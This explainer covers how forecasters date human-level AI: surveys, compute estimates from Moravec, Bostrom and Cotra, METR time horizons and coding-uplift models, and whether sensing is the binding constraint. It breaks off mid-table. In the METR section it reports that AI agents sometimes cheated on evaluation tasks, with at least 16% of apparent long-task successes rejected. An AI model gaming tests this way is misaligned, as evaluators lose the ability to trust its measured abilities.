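# Timelines for machine intelligence and the role of sensing in forecasts of human-level AI

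## What is being predicted, and what would make sensing decisive?

An artificial intelligence (AI) timeline is a forecast of when machines will reach a stated level of ability, usually that of humans. Human-level intelligence has been an aim of the field since its founding conference at Dartmouth College in 1956, and people have been predicting its arrival for almost as long. Forecasters today survey AI researchers, run prediction markets, extend trends in test scores, or calculate when computers will have the processing power of a brain.

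Many forecasts of human-level AI assume that computing power ("compute") determines when it will arrive. A rival view is that a machine will not match a person until it can see and feel its surroundings about as well as a person can, however fast its chips are. The two views are hard to compare because "human-level" covers several targets, some of which involve no physical work, and people who say that the senses hold AI back may mean any of four different things.

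### How to read a timeline

A single date doesn't show how sure the forecaster is, so a careful timeline gives the probability that the machine will exist by each year. Suppose a forecaster sees a 10% chance that some machine will exist within 5 years, a 50% chance within 20 years and a 90% chance within 70. Those three points lie on a rising curve. People usually quote the 50% point, or median, but on its own it leaves out most of what she believes. She also puts 40% on the years from 5 to 20, another 40% on the following 50 years, and the last 10% on everything later, including never. The machine's arrival in year 4 would surprise her, but her forecast gave some probability to a date that early.

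Her curve should also move as time passes without the machine. Suppose five years go by. The 10% she had placed on those years is ruled out, leaving 90%, and half of that is 45%. Her new median is the year at which the old curve reached 55% (10 plus 45), a little later than year 20. Her median can slip by that much without her having changed her mind.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) put questions of this kind to 2,778 AI researchers. Half of them named the years by which they thought the probability would reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and the other half gave probabilities for fixed years. The team fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. If one researcher gives 90% by year 10 and another gives 10%, the average is 50%, which neither of them believes. A later reanalysis, AI Impacts' *How should we analyse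 survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, uses the median of the responses instead and reports the years at which the probability reaches 20%, 50% and 80%.

Most timelines are also conditional. For one of their main questions, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) assumes no substantial deliberate slowdown. A reader who thinks a war or a restrictive treaty is likely has reason to expect later dates than these forecasts give.

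### What the forecasts are about

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the most common name for the target and the least exact. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and human researchers checked, treats AGI as a family of related concepts. It also separates three moments that forecasters tend to merge: when a capability first exists, probably inside the company that developed it; when people build it into widely used products; and when it begins to affect productivity, jobs or national security. Computer scientists usually forecast the first and economists the third, so an early date from a computer scientist and a late date from an economist can both be right.

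Surveys use more exact wording. Grace and colleagues define high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as achieved when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human ...". Full automation of labour (FAOL) arrives when machines could do the same for every occupation. Other surveys use HLMI for easier targets. Sarma and colleagues quote an older definition from Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, under which machines need only "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human". *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) uses the H for "human-level" and sets the threshold at more than 90% of the tasks in O\*NET, a database of what workers in current occupations do. A machine could meet that threshold while failing at nearly a tenth of the tasks, all of which could be fiddly manual ones.

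Read literally, HLMI and FAOL both include plumbing and surgery and should arrive at about the same time, but respondents place them decades apart. Grace and colleagues do not know why. They suggest, among other explanations, that people picture physical manipulation when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. The FAOL question also came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons and other occupations. Convergence Analysis' *Timelines to Transformative AI* suggests instead that the word "automation" may make people think of machines already at work. Respondents were told to consider feasibility and ignore adoption, but the question is easy to misread. Sarma and colleagues, for example, describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment.

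Many definitions of AGI deliberately leave out the body. METR's *AGI*, a briefing from an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reserves the term for AI that automates "the vast majority of non-physical work at an expert level", and says general-purpose robots might follow. In *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023) hold that physical skill makes a system more general but isn't required for AGI. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), which scores systems on a battery of mental abilities, omits motor skills and touch because it aims to measure the mind and not its "actuators or sensors". *From Checklists to Clusters* (2025) points out that a system could score 95% on a test of this type without having motor control, a sense of touch or the ability to find its way around a building.

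Non-physical work still involves looking at things. An office worker reads charts, checks photographs and finds the right button on a screen. *Why We Don't Have AGI Yet* (2023) describes a "Helen-Hawking" model of AGI, after Helen Keller and Stephen Hawking, in which a machine thinks at human level without human-level senses or dexterity. Even that machine needs some channel to the world, and the paper suggests a screen, a keyboard and a mouse.

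Other definitions include physical tasks. Morris and colleagues list Gary Marcus's proposal that an AGI should be able to work as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, which is similar to Steve Wozniak's "coffee test", and note that it requires a robot. OpenAI's charter refers to outperforming people at "most economically valuable work", which could be read as including or excluding physical work. The forecaster Ajeya Cotra proposed the most demanding target in the newsletter Planned Obsolescence in January 2026. She suggested forecasting a "self-sufficient AI population", meaning AI systems, with their machinery, that could go on copying themselves if every human died. They would have to mine quartz, make chips and keep power stations running. Cotra objects that different people take phrases like "cognitive tasks" to mean very different things.

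Some models of computing power use transformative AI as their target, which is defined by its effects rather than by a list of abilities. Sarma and colleagues trace the term to Holden Karnofsky, who meant AI that causes a change at least as large as the agricultural or industrial revolution.

| Target | Must the machine see? | Must it touch and move things? |
|---|---|---|
| HLMI, "every task" | Yes | Yes, though respondents may not have read it so |
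| FAOL, every occupation | Yes | Yes |
| AGI as non-physical work | In practice, at least a screen | No |
| AGI including robotics | Yes | Yes |
| Self-sufficient AI population | Yes | Yes, on an industrial scale |
| Transformative AI | Depends on how the change comes about | Depends on how the change comes about |

The word "every" has a mathematical consequence. If a target requires all human abilities, it arrives when the slowest of them does:

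T(target) = max{T(reasoning), T(sight), T(manipulation), …}

where each T is the year in which machines reach human level at that ability. Under this rule one laggard sets the date, however early the rest arrive. Replace "every" with "most" and the machine can qualify with clumsy hands. *Superintelligence Strategy* draws a practical moral from such cases: *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) recommends tracking specific dangerous capabilities, since an AI system could threaten national security and still fall short of "AGI" because it cannot fold clothes.

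### Sensing, perception and embodiment

Sensing is taking in signals from the world, as a camera does with light or a fingertip does with pressure. Perception turns those signals into usable knowledge, such as that a mug is on the table, its handle points left, and it has begun to slip. Embodiment means having a real or simulated body through which a system senses and acts.

A system can have sensing, perception or embodiment without having all three. A webcam senses light but doesn't perceive anything. A language model that describes a holiday photograph perceives without having a body or a sensor of its own, since somebody else's camera collected the light. A character in a simulated world can have a body but no physical sensors.

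Researchers differ on how to classify sensing, perception and movement. *From the Pursuit of Universal AGI Architecture to Systematic Approach* (2023) assigns the reception of signals to a "sensorimotor" level and perception to a "cognitive" level above it. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, by Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), combines the two, defining perception as the ability to "extract and process sensory information from the environment". It places movement under a separate faculty, generation, with speech and text. It treats a score below the human median on any of its ten faculties, including perception, as a significant weakness. Poor vision could therefore hold a system back on this measure even if the system was not intended for physical work.

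The distinction matters because an engineer who lacks a sensor has to invent or buy one, while an engineer whose system perceives poorly needs more computation, better training data or a better method.

### What it would take for sensing to be decisive

Sensing would be decisive if it were the binding constraint on when human-level AI arrives. If the arrival date is a function T(c, d, s, a) of compute c, sensory data d, sensor quality s and algorithm quality a, the binding constraint is the input for which a slight increase, with the others held fixed, would bring T forward most.

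That comparison needs a common unit, because it isn't clear how doubling a robot's sense of touch compares with doubling its compute. Money can serve as that unit. The question is then how many months sooner human-level AI would arrive if developers spent an extra billion dollars on chips, and how many if they spent it on artificial skin.

Grace and colleagues asked a similar question about the past. Respondents estimated how much AI progress would have been lost if only half as much of some input had been available over the previous decade. The five inputs were researcher effort, the falling cost of computation, work on training datasets, funding and progress in algorithms. Sensors were not included, though the same question would work for them.

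The input that limits progress can change over time. Once cheap tactile sensors exist, the shortage may move to recordings of touch, and then to the compute for learning from them. Inputs can also replace one another. A developer with enough compute can simulate a million hours of grasping and collect fewer hours from real robots. To the extent that this works, an apparent shortage of sensory data is really a shortage of compute. Whether sensing is decisive also depends on what kind of AI is being forecast. Better artificial skin cannot speed the arrival of an AGI that only does desk work, unless the system learns something from touch that desk work requires.

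### Four claims about the senses

People who give the senses priority may hold any of these:

- Perception is the hardest part of intelligence to compute.
- A machine needs sensory data to learn what people know.
- The sensors themselves are missing, touch above all.
- Machines will take over the tasks that need perception last.

People who believe that perception is the hardest part of intelligence to compute already accept that compute matters, and they think perception determines how much a machine needs. If they are right, then at any given level of compute, machines should do worse at seeing than at reasoning problems that people find at least as hard. Their sight should also improve as compute grows, even with the same cameras and data. If compute is the constraint but perception makes no special demands on it, sight and reasoning should improve at roughly the same rate. It would count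 against the claim if a small model that needs little compute saw well while much larger ones still reasoned badly, or if errors of sight persisted through a hundredfold increase in compute. Persistent errors would suggest that the constraint is data or method.

The argument about sensory data concerns how machines learn, so it applies even to an AGI that does no physical tasks. Morris and colleagues, who exclude physical tasks from their definition, accept that a machine may need a body to acquire the world knowledge that some cognitive tasks require. Sarma and colleagues report a stronger position from the computer scientist Yann LeCun, who holds that text-predicting models cannot reach human-level intelligence, partly because they lack "sensory grounding", the connection between words and the things they stand for. If he is right, models that learn from text alone should level off on questions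 about weight, space or pouring water, and adding video or touch to their training should improve their answers, even to written questions. If compute is the constraint, text-only models should keep improving as they grow. The cleanest experiment would train two models with equal compute, one on text and one on text and video. Without that control, any gain from video might come only from the extra computation spent on it.

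One way to test whether a robot's sensors are good enough is to have a person operate it remotely, seeing only through its cameras and feeling only what its fingers register. If the operator can thread a needle and the robot's own program cannot, the sensors are good enough and the problem is in the program, which more compute or data might fix. If the operator also fails, no amount of compute is likely to help much with the same hardware. That hardware includes motors and joints, so the operator might fail because the hand is stiff rather than because it senses touch poorly. To isolate touch, an experimenter would have to keep the hand and change only its skin. If compute is the constraint, the robot should improve with a larger controller and the same sensors.

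The prediction that machines will take over perceptual tasks last is about order, and it could come true for reasons unrelated to perception, such as the price of robots or the law on who may drive a lorry. It also has no bearing on when machines will reach a target that excludes physical work. If compute alone determined the order, tasks would be automated according to how much computation they take, with manual and desk jobs mixed together. If perception holds machines back, perceptual jobs should be automated late whether or not they need hands. Reading an X-ray takes perception but no hands, while making a hospital bed takes both. If both jobs are among the last to be automated, perception is the most obvious explanation. If only bed-making is, the cause is more likely to be the robot's hands, its sense of touch or its price.

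## How is computing power turned into a date?

A forecast based on computing power needs three numbers: how much computation human-level AI requires, how much of it a given sum of money buys today, and how quickly that amount grows. If R is the requirement, C is what the money buys now and D is the time C takes to double, then

years to wait = D × log₂(R / C)

Price lists and records of old computers supply C and D. Nothing comparable exists for R, so forecasters have borrowed it from the brain.

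### From the eye to the brain

The best-known attempt is by a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, Moravec (1998), in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* He started from the retina, the thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye, because biologists understood it well and because robot vision programs already did a similar job. About a million nerve fibres leave the retina, each carrying a signal about an edge or a movement in one small patch of the image. The retina gets through about ten such million-point images a second. A vision program needed about 100 computer instructions to detect one edge or movement, which gives

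1,000,000 points × 10 images per second × 100 instructions = 1,000,000,000 instructions per second

or 1,000 MIPS, where one MIPS is a million instructions per second. The brain, at 1,500 cubic centimetres, is about 100,000 times as large as the retina. Multiplying by that factor gives 100 million MIPS for the whole brain, or 10¹⁴ instructions per second.

The first half of this calculation compares the retina with programs that do roughly the same thing. The second half is much less certain, since it assumes that a cubic centimetre of brain tissue involved in planning does as much computing as a cubic centimetre of retina. The factor of 100,000 is also imprecise. Moravec describes the retina as less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick, and a full square centimetre would make the ratio 30,000. His neuron counts, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, give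 a ratio of only 1,000.

The result also works out to 1,000 instructions per second per neuron. Moravec concedes that this is probably too few to simulate a real neuron, which can fire 1,000 precisely timed pulses per second. His figure is for efficient programs that reproduce what a thousand neurons do together. Vision researchers had written such programs for the retina, but nobody knew how to write them for most of the brain.

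Moravec used chess to check his estimate of the brain's computing power. Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, examined 200 million positions a second. An ordinary computer needed about 16,000 instructions per position, so it would have had to run at about 3 million MIPS to match Deep Blue at chess. That is a thirtieth of Moravec's figure for the brain, and he thought it plausible that Kasparov could apply a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess. But no one had measured that fraction, and if Deep Blue had won with a tenth of the power, one three-hundredth might have seemed just as plausible.

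He had reached 10¹⁴ in stages. Moravec (2004), in *Robot Predictions Evolution*, recounts three estimates, each with its own machine and date:

| Period | Method | Operations per second | Hardware he expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1970s | Compare switching in the brain with switching in circuits | 10¹² | A million linked chips, for a few billion dollars, about ten years after 1974 |
| Mid-1980s | Scale up from the retina by number of neurons | 10¹³ | A $10,000 computer by about 2020 or 2030 |
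| 1990s | Scale up from the retina by volume | 10¹⁴ | A $1,000 personal computer by about 2030 |

He switched from neurons to volume because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The computing requirement rose a hundredfold in all. The date for cheap hardware still barely moved between the second and third estimates, even though the target price had fallen to a tenth, because computing had become cheaper faster than he expected.

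Moravec's first estimate struck his colleagues as absurdly pessimistic. AI laboratories had machines of about 1 MIPS, a millionth of what he said they needed. His adviser John McCarthy, a founder of the field, believed that existing computers were fast enough and that the field still needed theoretical breakthroughs. *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE"* (1976), a note kept in McCarthy's computer files, replies to an early paper by Moravec and warns that, with a billion times the processing power, the ideas of the time still might not produce human-level intelligence, or even human-level vision.

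### From a number to a date

Moravec got a date by extending a chart of how much computing $1,000 would buy. He wrote in *Power and Presence* (1998) that computer power doubled every two years from the 1950s to the 1970s, every 18 months in the 1980s and every year by the late 1990s. Under the formula at the start of this section, the date depends heavily on which of these rates continues. In 1998 a typical AI or robotics program ran on about 500 MIPS. The figure for the brain was 200,000 times higher, or 17.6 doublings. The gap closes in about 2016 at one doubling a year, in 2024 at one every 18 months, and in 2033 at one every two years. Moravec's own estimate, read from his chart, was "the 2020s".

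That was his date for cheap hardware, and he gave two others. He expected the largest supercomputers to have more than enough power within about a decade, by 2008 or so. He didn't expect anyone to use them for AI, because a machine costing tens of millions of dollars was too valuable to use for imitating one person. He expected intelligence itself to take about half a century, until around 2050. By then machines would have mastered even locomotion, hand-eye coordination and social interaction, the skills he expected to come last (an ordering related to what is now called Moravec's paradox). A supercomputer that passes 10¹⁴ operations a second therefore tests only the earliest of his three dates.

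If his factor for scaling from retina to brain is ten times too high or too low, the date moves by about 3.3 doublings (log₂ 10). That is a little over three years if computing power per dollar doubles every year, five years if it doubles every 18 months, and between six and seven if it doubles every two years. An error in the doubling time can move the date further, because it applies to the whole gap. If each of the 17.6 doublings takes two years instead of the expected one, the date moves back by almost 18 years.

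The date also depends on the price at which a machine counts as affordable. Moravec set it at $1,000. Grace (2015), writing for AI Impacts, thought someone would build a human-level machine once it cost about $1 million, since a computer that replaces a $50-an-hour worker around the clock for three years is worth about that much. Using her threshold instead of Moravec's brings the date forward by a bit over a decade. Grace also converted Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power into the unit researchers now use, FLOP (arithmetic operations on decimal numbers). She got about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP per second and estimated that renting that much hardware in 2015 cost about $3 an hour. She observed that if Moravec was right about the brain and hardware mattered far more than software, the robot revolution should already have begun.

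Nvidia's B200, a data-centre chip on sale in 2026, performs about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers. That is twenty times Moravec's estimate of 10¹⁴, or almost seventy times the figure after Grace's conversion. The comparison is rough, because the chip's operations are simple multiplications and additions done in bulk, not general-purpose instructions. The chip costs tens of thousands of dollars. Moravec also had a memory requirement, which people seldom quote. He allowed one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses, or 100 million megabytes. A B200 has a little under 200,000 megabytes, so it would take more than 500 of them to hold that much. Large AI data centres have far more chips than that, so a developer who can use one can meet both of Moravec's hardware requirements.

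### Bostrom's range

Bostrom (1998), in *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, took Moravec's figure as a lower bound and added an upper one. He multiplied 10¹¹ neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal. The product is 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which he rounded to 10¹⁷ operations per second. He counted every signal as useful for this bound, but thought the true number might be much lower because neurons often have to fire in large groups for their signals to stand out from the brain's background noise. He saw no reason to think the retina is more wasteful than the rest of the brain. Evolution has probably optimised simple tasks like edge detection better than abstract thought, in which case Moravec's method would, if anything, overstate the requirement.

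The fastest supercomputer in December 1997 performed 1.5 × 10¹² operations a second. Bostrom assumed that computing power would double every 12 to 18 months and calculated that supercomputers would reach the lower bound for the brain's computing power between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. The thousandfold gap between the bounds therefore shifts the date by 11 to 16 years. AI researchers might wait up to ten years longer for access to these machines.

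Bostrom thought that a machine that learned as a brain does would need not only hardware but also the right learning rules, a suitable initial structure and a rich flow of sensory input. He made what he called a wild guess that neuroscientists would understand enough about the learning rules and initial structure in about fifteen years. He considered the sensory input "easily provided even with present technology". Video cameras, microphones and tactile sensors would supply it, and robot limbs and a loudspeaker would let the machine act on its surroundings. *When Machines Outsmart Humans*, another essay on Bostrom's website, likewise lists hardware, software and input/output as the three things AI needs, and counts the third as already available.

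That was a reasonable claim about sensors for sight and hearing. A camera in 1998 could already deliver more images than any computer could interpret. But to give a machine a child's experience, someone also has to put it in situations worth learning from, or record them. Bostrom gave no date for this ingredient, though he gave one for each of the others.

IBM's Blue Gene/L passed the lower bound in 2005, and Bostrom wrote in a postscript that year that there had been no dramatic breakthrough in general AI. In a 2008 postscript, he explained that he had only meant to set out the case for superintelligence by 2033, and that he put its probability at less than 50%.

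### From running a brain to training one

Moravec and Bostrom both estimated the computing power needed to run a fully developed mind. But an adult brain is the product of decades of learning and, before that, hundreds of millions of years of evolution. Moravec partly recognized this. He imagined factory computers, perhaps 1,000 times as powerful as the one inside a robot, that would do the learning once and pass the result to every copy. He didn't include the computing power for that learning when he estimated his date.

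*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020), a report written at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, bases a forecast of transformative AI (TAI) on the brain's computing power. Cotra asked how much compute developers would need to train a transformative model with 2020 methods, and when they could afford it. For the brain's speed, she relied on a separate Open Philanthropy study that compared four estimation methods and drew on conversations with more than 30 experts. Her central estimate was 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, and she assumed that an artificial system would need about ten times as much.

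Cotra used six estimates, called anchors, of how much computation went into making the brain. Two of them add up computation directly. The lifetime anchor starts with a brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, which performs 10²⁴ FLOP. Cotra raised this about a thousandfold because AI systems learn less efficiently than people. GPT-3, for example, the leading language model of 2020, had trained on as much text as a person could read in about 100 lifetimes. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that the average ancestor had the brainpower of a nematode worm, about 10⁴ FLOP per second, and that 10²¹ ancestors were alive at any time. Over 10¹⁶ seconds of evolution, that comes to 10⁴¹ FLOP.

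The other four anchors use a formula:

training compute = F × H × K × P^α

F is the computation the model performs per "subjective second", the time it needs to process as much as a person does in one second. For a model that reads text, a subjective second covers three or four words. P is the number of parameters, the values adjusted during training. K and α describe how the number of training examples grows with P, and Cotra estimated them from theory and from experiments on existing networks. H, the effective horizon length, is the amount of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has made it better or worse. Feedback is almost immediate for a model that predicts the next word, but might take months for one that runs a company. Because H is a multiplier, a horizon 1,000 times longer means 1,000 times more compute. Cotra called H her biggest source of uncertainty.

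The table gives the weight she put on each anchor. The medians are from Epoch AI's 2022 summary of her report. Epoch AI is a research institute that studies trends in AI.

| Anchor | What sets the requirement | Median training compute (FLOP) | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's activity from birth to 32, adjusted upwards | 10²⁸ | 5% |
| Short-horizon network | Brain-like computing speed, feedback within about 17 minutes | 10³² | 20% |
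| Genome | As many parameters as the human genome has bytes | 10³³ | 10% |
| Medium-horizon network | Feedback after 17 minutes to 12 days | 3 × 10³⁴ | 30% |
| Long-horizon network | Feedback after 12 days to 32 years | 10³⁷ | 15% |
| Evolution | The activity of all ancestral nervous systems | 10⁴¹ | 10% |
| None of these | More than the evolution anchor | – | 10% |

Cotra then reduced the probability of low compute requirements. The largest training run of 2019, for the game-playing system AlphaStar, used about 10²³ FLOP and cost about $1 million. She reasoned that if that much compute could produce a transformative model, some company would have built one. She therefore set the probability of requirements that low to about zero and reduced it for all requirements up to 10²⁷ FLOP.

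To estimate supply, Cotra projected effective compute, which is the product of the money developers spend on a training run, the FLOP each dollar buys, and the efficiency of their algorithms. Algorithmic efficiency doubles when the same result takes half the computation. According to Epoch AI's summary, she assumed that the price of compute halves about every 2.5 years, that algorithms double in efficiency every two to three years, and that spending doubles every two years after 2025, up to 1% of the largest economy's GDP. The chance of transformative AI by a given year is then the chance that the compute required is no greater than the effective compute available. This came to about 8% by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100. The median was 2052, which Cotra rounded to 2050.

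### The growth rate and the feedback loops

A growth rate contributed more to the error in Cotra's forecast than the anchors did, although the anchors attracted most of the argument. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a 2026 retrospective on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, compares her inputs with Epoch AI's later measurements. Her projections for spending and chip prices were close, but she expected algorithms to improve by about 30% a year, and their efficiency actually tripled each year. Effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year instead of the 3.6-fold she had projected. The middle of her range is about twelve orders of magnitude (factors of ten) above GPT-3. Covering that distance takes almost 22 years at a steady 3.6-fold a year and less than 12 years at 10.7-fold.

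Cotra based her estimate of how fast algorithms improve mainly on a study of machine vision by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They measured how much compute it took to match AlexNet, an image-recognition network from 2012, and found that the amount halved about every 16 months. Cotra assumed slower progress, partly because a transformative system might need separate advances in vision, language and motor control. She said she had spent less time on this input than on any other. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones, and by 2019 matching AlexNet was easy.

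Her model also assumes that AI doesn't affect the growth rate. Tom Davidson's 2023 takeoff model drops that assumption. In it, as AI systems take over parts of AI research, algorithms and chips improve faster, which raises effective compute and lets AI take over more of the research. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, adding this feedback loop moved the median ten years earlier, from 2053 to 2043. When John Crox reran Davidson's model in 2025 with growth rates corrected to match Epoch AI's measurements, the date moved another 13 years earlier, to 2030.

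Epoch AI's GATE model, published in 2025, extends the loop to the whole economy. More effective compute lets AI do a larger share of the tasks people are paid for. That raises output, and investors put part of the extra output into chips and research, which raises effective compute again. In both models, feedback changes how fast the world approaches the amount of compute at which AI can do everything, but the user still has to enter that amount.

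### Does the brain constrain the date?

In 2021 Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers on the risks of advanced AI, argued that all such forecasts fail because the date depends on three things and forecasters can graph only the first. These are how much computing power exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much computing power a mind requires at each level of knowledge. The brain is evidence of how much computation evolution needed, but evolution's methods were unlike any engineer's. Yudkowsky compared this with energy. The brain runs on about 20 watts, yet nobody would predict that human-level AI will arrive when computers can draw 20 watts, because people know that brains and chips use energy differently. He thought they would see the same mistake in forecasts based on computation if they knew how brains and future AI systems compute. McCarthy had expressed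 similar doubts in 1976.

One answer, in Cotra's report, is to treat the method as giving a loose upper limit on the date. If developers could afford to train a transformative model by brute force in some year, then somebody will probably have done it by that year, either by brute force or by a cheaper method. New ideas can only make the date earlier. Yudkowsky replied that the limit holds only if brute force works at all, and he expected models built like GPT-3 to stop improving not far beyond GPT-3's level. That expectation was wrong, as models of this general kind kept improving while developers made them larger. As of 2026, *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* finds no change of method large enough to undermine Cotra's framework. It also credits Yudkowsky with a sound argument for expecting AI before 2050, which was that either the existing methods would succeed early or people would find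 better ones in the meantime.

A second answer is that a lack of compute limited past progress. Epoch AI points out that researchers had proposed many of the successful techniques of deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks) decades before anyone had enough compute to make them competitive. The comparison with watts also fails because experiments show that neural networks' performance improves in a regular way as training compute grows, and nobody has found a similar rule for electricity except through the computing it powers.

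But that evidence comes from AI systems, not brains, so Yudkowsky was largely right on the narrower point. The medians of Cotra's anchors run from 10²⁸ to 10⁴¹, a range of thirteen orders of magnitude. Crossing that range takes about 23 years if effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, and less than 13 years if it grows 10.7-fold. A comparison with the brain can suggest which decades to consider, but the date within them depends mostly on growth rates that have nothing to do with biology.

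### Sensory data as a given

These forecasts use the senses mainly to estimate the brain's computing power. Moravec used the eye to estimate how many instructions per second would match a given amount of nerve tissue. Bostrom's 2005 postscript adds an estimate based on hearing. Researchers who had reproduced the early stages of hearing on a computer also arrived at about 10¹⁴ operations per second for the whole brain. The agreement is some evidence that the eye isn't an unusual case, but it can't support extrapolating to the rest of the brain, since both estimates scale up from the first steps of perception.

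Learning from the senses plays almost no part in Cotra's calculation. She assumes that developers have the "requisite data and environments" when she estimates the chance that her anchors are high enough. Her formula includes the number of examples a model must process and the computation for processing them, but nothing for collecting them. When she works out the ratio of computation to parameters, she gives little weight to models that only process images, because she expects a transformative model to have more in common with systems that handle language or learn by trial and error. She acknowledges that missing datasets might delay AI in the first few years even if the compute is affordable.

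In the notation T(c, d, s, a) from the previous section, these forecasts vary compute and algorithms but assume enough sensory data and good enough sensors. That was a fair approximation for models that learn from text, which developers could copy cheaply from the internet. But a robot hand needs recordings of touch, and the internet has almost none. Moravec's and Cotra's calculations would stay the same even if collecting those recordings took twenty years.

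## How are dates drawn from what AI systems can already do?

Forecasters who distrust comparisons with the brain can instead measure what AI systems can do now, estimate how fast that is growing, and extend the trend to the ability they are forecasting. The formula from the previous section still applies, with ability in place of computing power. R, the level required, is still its weak point, because it isn't obvious what score on a test of today's AI would show that a machine could do a person's job.

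### Measuring ability in hours

The evaluation organisation METR scores AI systems by the length of the tasks they can complete, measured in human working time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a system's 50% time horizon as the task length at which the system is expected to succeed half the time.

To find it, METR begins with more than a hundred tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a program can mark. It pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to complete the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts. Where it has no reliable timings, it often uses an expert's estimate. An AI agent (a language model with tools that let it act on a computer) then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for runs in which it cheated.

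Agents do better on short tasks than on long ones, so METR fits a falling curve to the results:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here t is the time a person needs for the task, h is the 50% horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the probability of success is one half. The 80% horizon is the value of t at which that probability is 0.8, which is a quarter of h if β is 1.

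A two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can work unattended. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. They also don't have an even chance of success on every two-hour task. GPT-5's horizon was about 2 hours 17 minutes, but of the tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

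According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, the leading 50% horizon was 16 hours or more by October 2026, and the leading 80% horizon was three to four hours. METR warns that its current tasks can't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that few of the tasks are very long, and that the human times for the long ones are more often guesses. METR's estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from early 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cheating also makes the estimates less reliable, and Metavert reports that reviewers rejected at least 16% of the apparent successes on tasks longer than eight hours.

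The growth rate depends on how far back the trend goes. METR (2026) calculated that the 50% horizon had doubled every 196.5 days over the whole record, since 2019. For models since 2023, Metavert gives a doubling time of 129 days, with an interval from 104 to 158.

If the horizon was 16 hours in May 2026, a month of full-time work (about 167 hours) is 3.4 doublings away, and a year's work (about 2,000 hours) is 7. At 129 days per doubling, the horizon would reach a month in mid-2027 and a year in autumn 2028. At 196.5 days, those dates become early 2028 and early 2030.

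Neither length is an obvious threshold for automating a job. The people METR timed were new to each task, as a freelancer would be, and someone who already knew the project would have been faster. The tasks are also tidier than most work, which involves other people and results that no program can score. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks and scored substantially lower when their work was judged as a whole.

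### From coding to all white-collar work

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the 2025 scenario AI 2027, uses milestones that don't refer to a test score. It defines the first two by what an AI company would choose:

- Automated Coder: the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI to write code.
- Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR): a company would sooner rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI.
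- Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI): AI that is better than top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and can therefore automate all white-collar work.

The group's AI Futures Model simulates the path from one milestone to the next. AI first takes over coding, then "research taste", the judgement of which experiments are worth running. The model has a feedback loop like the one in Tom Davidson's takeoff model, so each step brings the next one sooner. To produce dates, it needs an estimate of how much effective compute an Automated Coder requires, which the original version derived from METR's time horizons.

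Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, raise two objections to that method, which was their own. They don't know what time horizon an Automated Coder would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. People also disagree about whether the doublings will speed up as effective compute grows, and the answer can change the forecast date a great deal.

In August 2026 they switched to a measure they like better, coding uplift, which is the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they track uplift minus 1 and assume that it grows exponentially. Daniel Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an Automated Coder:

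(20 − 1) / (2 − 1) = 19

log₂ 19 ≈ 4.25 doublings

4.25 × 5 months ≈ 21 months

That gives May 2028. Kokotajlo chose the starting figure by weighing conflicting sources. A METR study found an uplift between 1.04 and 1.2, though METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part. In an April 2026 survey by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, employees' answers averaged 4.

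The doubling time also comes mainly from Anthropic's surveys. The uplift reported in them rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so uplift minus 1 went from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. The team lengthened this to 3.5 months because one model, Claude Mythos Preview, was above the company's long-term trend. Kokotajlo chose five months, partly in deference to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

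Changing one input at a time shows how much each matters:

| Change to Kokotajlo's inputs | Doublings needed | Automated Coder arrives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.25 | May 2028 |
| Uplift today is 4, as in Anthropic's survey | 2.7 | September 2027 |
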